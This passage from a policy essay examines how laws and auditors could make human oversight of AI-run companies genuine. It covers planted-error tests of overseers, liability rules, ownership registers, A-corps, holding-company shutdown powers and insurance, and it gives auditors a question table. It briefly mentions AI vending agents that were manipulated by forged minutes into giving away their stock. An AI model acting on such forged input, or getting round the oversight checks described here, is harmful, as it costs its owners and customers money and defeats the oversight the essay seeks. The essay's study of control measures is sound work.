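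The overseer's own account is not much more reliable, even when it is honest. In an experiment described in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes worked correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a defect without warning. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They had run generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, or had seen evidence of it and misread it.

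A more direct test is for an outside tester to put a bad action in the overseer's queue, such as a duplicate invoice or a job offer below the minimum wage. If she approved it, the system would record the miss and block the action. The ICO already lists a version of this, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as an option for organisations.

Twenty planted errors a year are enough to distinguish an overseer who checks the work from one who only signs it. An overseer who notices nothing scores 0, and one who catches 70% can expect to score 14, usually give or take about two. A pass mark of 5 would almost never fail the second overseer, while someone who catches only 5% of errors would reach it about 0.3% of the time.

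Twenty tests a year are too few to grade the overseers. With a pass mark of 12, an overseer who catches 70% of bad actions on average would fail in about 11% of years, and one who catches half would pass in about 25%. An overseer who rejected everything would score 20 out of 20, so the tester should also count how many sound actions the overseer refuses.

Airports have long experience of this method. Their software projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the inspector spots them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 inspectors at one European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance. About 100 tests per person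 gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the tests were hard enough. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what happens when the number of tests changes by a factor *k*:

new reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For 20 tests, *k* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.7, which gives 0.14 / 0.44, or about 0.32, so about two-thirds of the variation between inspectors' scores would be luck. Buser and colleagues cite advice that a score's reliability should be at least 0.8 before the score has consequences for an individual, which took more than 200 tests on average. But airport inspectors are all trained and do the job. Required humans might differ much more, from engineers to people who have never opened the log, and differences that large show up in far fewer tests.

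Airport inspectors who did better on the planted images were also more likely to catch real prohibited items when people tried to smuggle them through the checkpoint. Their odds of catching an item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in score. But inspectors did worse on the real items than on the images, so a score of 90% did not mean they would find 90% of weapons.

One reason may be that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 inspectors rated 600 of them and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software put the weapon among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% in a bag. A nominee could similarly learn what the tester's fake invoices look like. Testers would have to copy real mistakes by the company's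 own agents and replace the copies often.

Under EU rules, airport inspectors who score below the minimum must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. If the same rule applied to professional nominees, someone who signs for 300 companies would lose 300 fees by failing.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares checklists with experiments on overseers. A checklist takes few resources, but an organisation can tick every item while its overseers catch nothing. Experiments provide real evidence, but they need specialists and may have to be repeated when the system or the staff change. Planted errors lie between the two, because they test the overseer during her ordinary work. But they measure only whether she notices mistakes, and she could catch every false invoice without ever asking whether the company should be selling what it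 sells.

### Penalties that nobody else may pay

In the incentive model, an overseer is more likely to do the review when nobody else covers her penalty. A law could bar the company, its owner and their insurers from paying it, as Britain does for managers of financial firms. The owner could still pay her a higher fee in advance. That matters less, because she keeps the fee whether or not a court penalises her and so still gains by avoiding the penalty.

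Signers with little to lose can already charge less, and a ban on liability cover would widen their advantage. Suppose even a diligent overseer has a 0.2% chance each year that a court will blame her for a very large loss. If she owns a £500,000 house, the risk costs her £1,000 a year on average. It costs somebody with £5,000 only £10, so that person can do the job for £990 less.

Two changes would reduce this problem. The first is a fixed penalty that every overseer can afford, paid as a deposit before taking the post, so that rich and poor candidates have the same amount at stake. An owner might secretly lend the overseer the money, which would amount to an indemnity, and inspectors would have trouble finding the loan. The second is to link the penalty to the written task, so that an overseer who could prove she had done the listed work would owe nothing if the AI system failed in a way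 she could not have seen. That would make the post tolerable for careful people and would answer Fink's objection that overseers are held liable for failures they could not prevent.

Disqualification also works on people without assets, but only if they want to keep doing this work. Er Beng Hwa, the unemployed signer in Singapore, may not have planned to continue.

### Following the money

Ownership rules could bypass the required human altogether. Banks normally find a company's beneficial owner in three steps, which Knobel (2026) sets out from FATF's standard in *Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information*. They first look for anyone with 25% of the shares. If they find nobody, or have doubts, they look for anyone who has control by other means. If that fails too, they record a senior manager.

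In an AI-run company with no human owner, the third step could lead directly to the required human, and the bank's file would then name a hired signer as the person behind the company. This entry would satisfy the rule, but it would help an investigator no more than the name of a housekeeper in Vanuatu helped the British Virgin Islands agency that received it.

Knobel would look instead for whoever receives the money, because he expects people to keep setting up such companies for profit even if they leave the decisions to software. A passport alone wouldn't show who receives the money, so he suggests that registers collect details of assets, bank accounts, dividends and other payments as well. He would also use this test to rethink limited liability, so that at least one human could be liable for harm the company caused.

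It can be hard to decide who benefits. Suppose an AI-run company takes in $100,000 a year, pays $40,000 for computing, $30,000 to the developer of its AI model and $20,000 to freelancers, and sends the remaining $10,000 to Maria, who started it. Maria is clearly the person Knobel has in mind, although she receives the least. A rule based only on the size of payments would pick the computing supplier, so the law would have to separate profit from payment for goods and services, but Maria could then avoid the rule by calling her $10,000 a consultancy fee.

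Liability would also need a limit. Making Maria liable for a $2 million loss because she received $10,000 would scare off harmless investors, while asking her to return the $10,000 would not compensate anyone. The test seems more useful for finding people than for compensating victims. It also gives Maria a reason to worry about the company but does not otherwise make her watch it.

### A company built for AI managers

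Arbel and colleagues instead propose an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. The law would require it to have publicly named human owners but would not try to put a human in charge of daily decisions. They want it to solve two problems of identity. The "thin" problem is to connect each action by an AI system to a human. The "thick" problem is to sort AI systems, which can copy and merge themselves, into lasting units that a court can penalise.

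The owner would give an AI manager a digital key, and the manager could issue weaker keys to other programs. Anything signed with one of these keys would count as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp could not argue that a program had gone beyond its job, as an ordinary company sometimes can about an employee, because the law would not recognise the programs inside it as separate agents.

A public registry would list the owners and the information needed to check the keys. A supplier's computer could confirm in a fraction of a second that an order was genuine, much as a browser checks a website. The registry could also publish limits, so that an order for $12,000 from a program authorised to spend $10,000 would fail. Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to want such checks, but they would eventually make A-corps compulsory for AI agents that deal with the public, because a pedestrian hit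 by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check and some buyers and sellers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. A business that failed to check might share the liability.

The A-corp would also own the money and computing power that its AI managers need to pursue their goals. Paying court-ordered damages would make those goals harder to reach, so the managers would have a reason to obey the law whether or not they can feel fear. This is a theory about how capable agents will behave, and the vending machine agents that gave away their stock after reading forged minutes did not guard their assets this way. Arbel and colleagues reply that badly run A-corps will run out of money and disappear. That may be true, but their customers could lose money first.

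A-corps would deal with the record-keeping problem better than any other proposal, but two gaps remain. First, the registry would need to verify that the listed owner is the real one, or nominee providers would supply owners as they now supply directors. Second, Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an owner would normally lose only what was in the company. They acknowledge that an owner might take out all the assets as dividends and wind the company up. Courts can sometimes hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital, and Arbel and colleagues want them to do this more readily with A-corps. Requiring a minimum amount of capital would be more predictable.

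### A human company above the AI company

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes two companies instead of the A-corp's one. An AI system runs an operating company, which makes the contracts and holds the assets. A holding company owns the operating company, acts as its director, and can veto its decisions or shut it down. One human controls the holding company. Brensing would set up the companies in Cyprus or Malta, where a company can be a director, and is developing a pilot in Cyprus. In Britain the operating company would also need a human director.

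The operating company's articles would limit what it may do. It would publish quarterly reports, keep secure logs of important decisions and have an annual outside audit. Certain events, such as a breach of criminal law, would suspend the AI system automatically. Others, such as several well-founded complaints, would trigger a review.

Any design that adds a company lengthens the ownership chain an investigator has to trace. One holding company is ordinary, but the owner could put others above it in countries with closed registers. Brensing's outline does not prevent the human at the top from being a nominee or from controlling 500 holding companies.

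Brensing takes up the objection that the structure only moves responsibility around. He replies that the operating company exists to be responsible, whereas today responsibility is scattered among developers, suppliers and users. He adds that courts can ignore the separation between companies if somebody uses it to evade legal obligations, and that a victim would have an obvious defendant to start with, without first having to work out which human was at fault.

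The last point is a real advantage. The second is weaker, because a company that followed its published articles and still lost its customers' money probably hasn't evaded anything. The customers could sue the operating company, but it would have no money left, and the holding company would own nothing except shares in it. Brensing calls the holding company the "bearer of ultimate legal liability", but a limited company can pay only what it owns.

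The shutdown power might also be weaker than it looks. Brensing wants cooperation between humans and AI systems more than human control, and would direct half of the profits to research, legal work and advocacy, including on the possible legal recognition of AI. He expects an arbitrary shutdown to bring reputational damage and legal exposure. These risks could protect a useful business from an impulsive owner, but they could also make a cautious overseer wait for proof before using the power. The design would be safer if it allowed only one layer of holding company, required that company to keep capital of its own, and gave its human controller the written task and tests of a working overseer.

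### Insurance or capital in place of a person

If a victim mainly needs compensation, the law could require money instead of a human. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes a "digital peculium", which is capital or insurance registered for an AI agent and held much like an escrow account to pay for damage the agent causes. The paper compares AI agents whose owners cannot be found to ships, which maritime law treats as legal persons because they can do great harm while their owners are far away.

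*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains why such cover has to be compulsory. People or companies are "judgment-proof" when they own too little to pay for the harm they might do, and they have no reason to buy insurance against claims they could never pay. Suppose an AI-run company owns $5,000 and has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, but the company's own expected loss is $50. An insurer that had to pay the full $1 million would charge at least $10,000 a year. If better supervision cut the chance to 0.2%, the premium could fall to about $2,000, so supervision that cost less than $8,000 a year would save the company money.

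The insurer would then have a reason to care whether the overseer was really overseeing the AI, and it could make planted-error tests a condition of cover. This would work only if the insurer could estimate the risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which tries to estimate likely losses from records of agents' actions, notes that cyber insurers already struggle with scarce incident data and with losses that hit many customers at once. The second problem could be extreme with AI-run companies. If 10,000 insured companies each had an independent 1% chance of a claim, an insurer would expect about 100 claims a year. If they all used the same AI model and it developed a fault, all 10,000 might claim in the same week. Insurers have been excluding AI risks from some policies, so a government that made cover compulsory might also have to make sure that somebody sold it.

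A capital requirement is easier to check, since a registrar only has to confirm that the money is there. But a sum large enough to cover rare disasters would keep out most small businesses, and a small sum would protect few victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that minimum asset requirements may suit some situations and liability insurance others.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that human sponsors bear the liability at first, with insurance and collateral posted by the agents gradually taking over. The paper counts sponsors' tight control of their agents as a drawback of sponsor liability, but for anyone who wants a human to know what the company is doing, that control is the best reason to keep sponsor liability. Under the paper's insurance proposal, the insurer pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This would fit well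 with a penalty that nobody else may pay for the overseer, because the victim would not have to depend on the overseer's savings and the overseer would still have something to lose.

Insurance or capital could replace the required human as a source of compensation, but not as someone who can go to prison or notice that a company has started to sell something dangerous. Lawmakers could then require someone who is able to supervise, regardless of their personal wealth.

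### Questions for an auditor

If an auditor asks whether a company has a human overseer, the company will nearly always say yes. The questions below ask for things that someone hired only as a name would find hard to produce.

| Question | Convincing evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What did the overseer last stop or change, and why? | A dated log entry, with reasons and the result | No example, or only spelling corrections |
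| How many companies does this person serve, and how long does each take? | Hours that fit into a working year | Hundreds of posts, or no record of time |
| How many planted errors did the overseer catch, and how many sound actions did they reject? | Scores from an outside tester | No tests, or tests that the owner wrote and marked |
| Can the overseer stop the system and freeze the accounts today? | A demonstration | A need to ask the owner or the software supplier first |
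| Where did the company's money go last quarter? | An explanation that matches the bank statements | A summary that the AI system wrote |
| What does the overseer know that did not come from the AI system? | Calls with customers, bank records, visits | Only the system's own reports |
| Who can dismiss the overseer, and what happened after the last refusal? | Notice and reasons on file | An undated resignation, or a quick replacement |
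| What would the overseer personally lose by neglecting the job? | A deposit, a licence or an uninsured penalty | An indemnity, or nothing to lose |
| Who profits from the company? | Names and payments | "The agent handles that" |

The question about outside information comes from the Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline, whose staff had information beyond the software's score. On the first question, a year without changes does not prove neglect, because a good AI system may give its overseer little to correct. Planted errors are the best way to tell neglect from a system that needs few corrections.

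The auditor should also choose which decisions to examine. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruitment process in which a hiring manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with one click because of a low automated score. Both decisions have a manager's name on them, and a company that picked its own examples would show the auditor the decision the manager had weighed.
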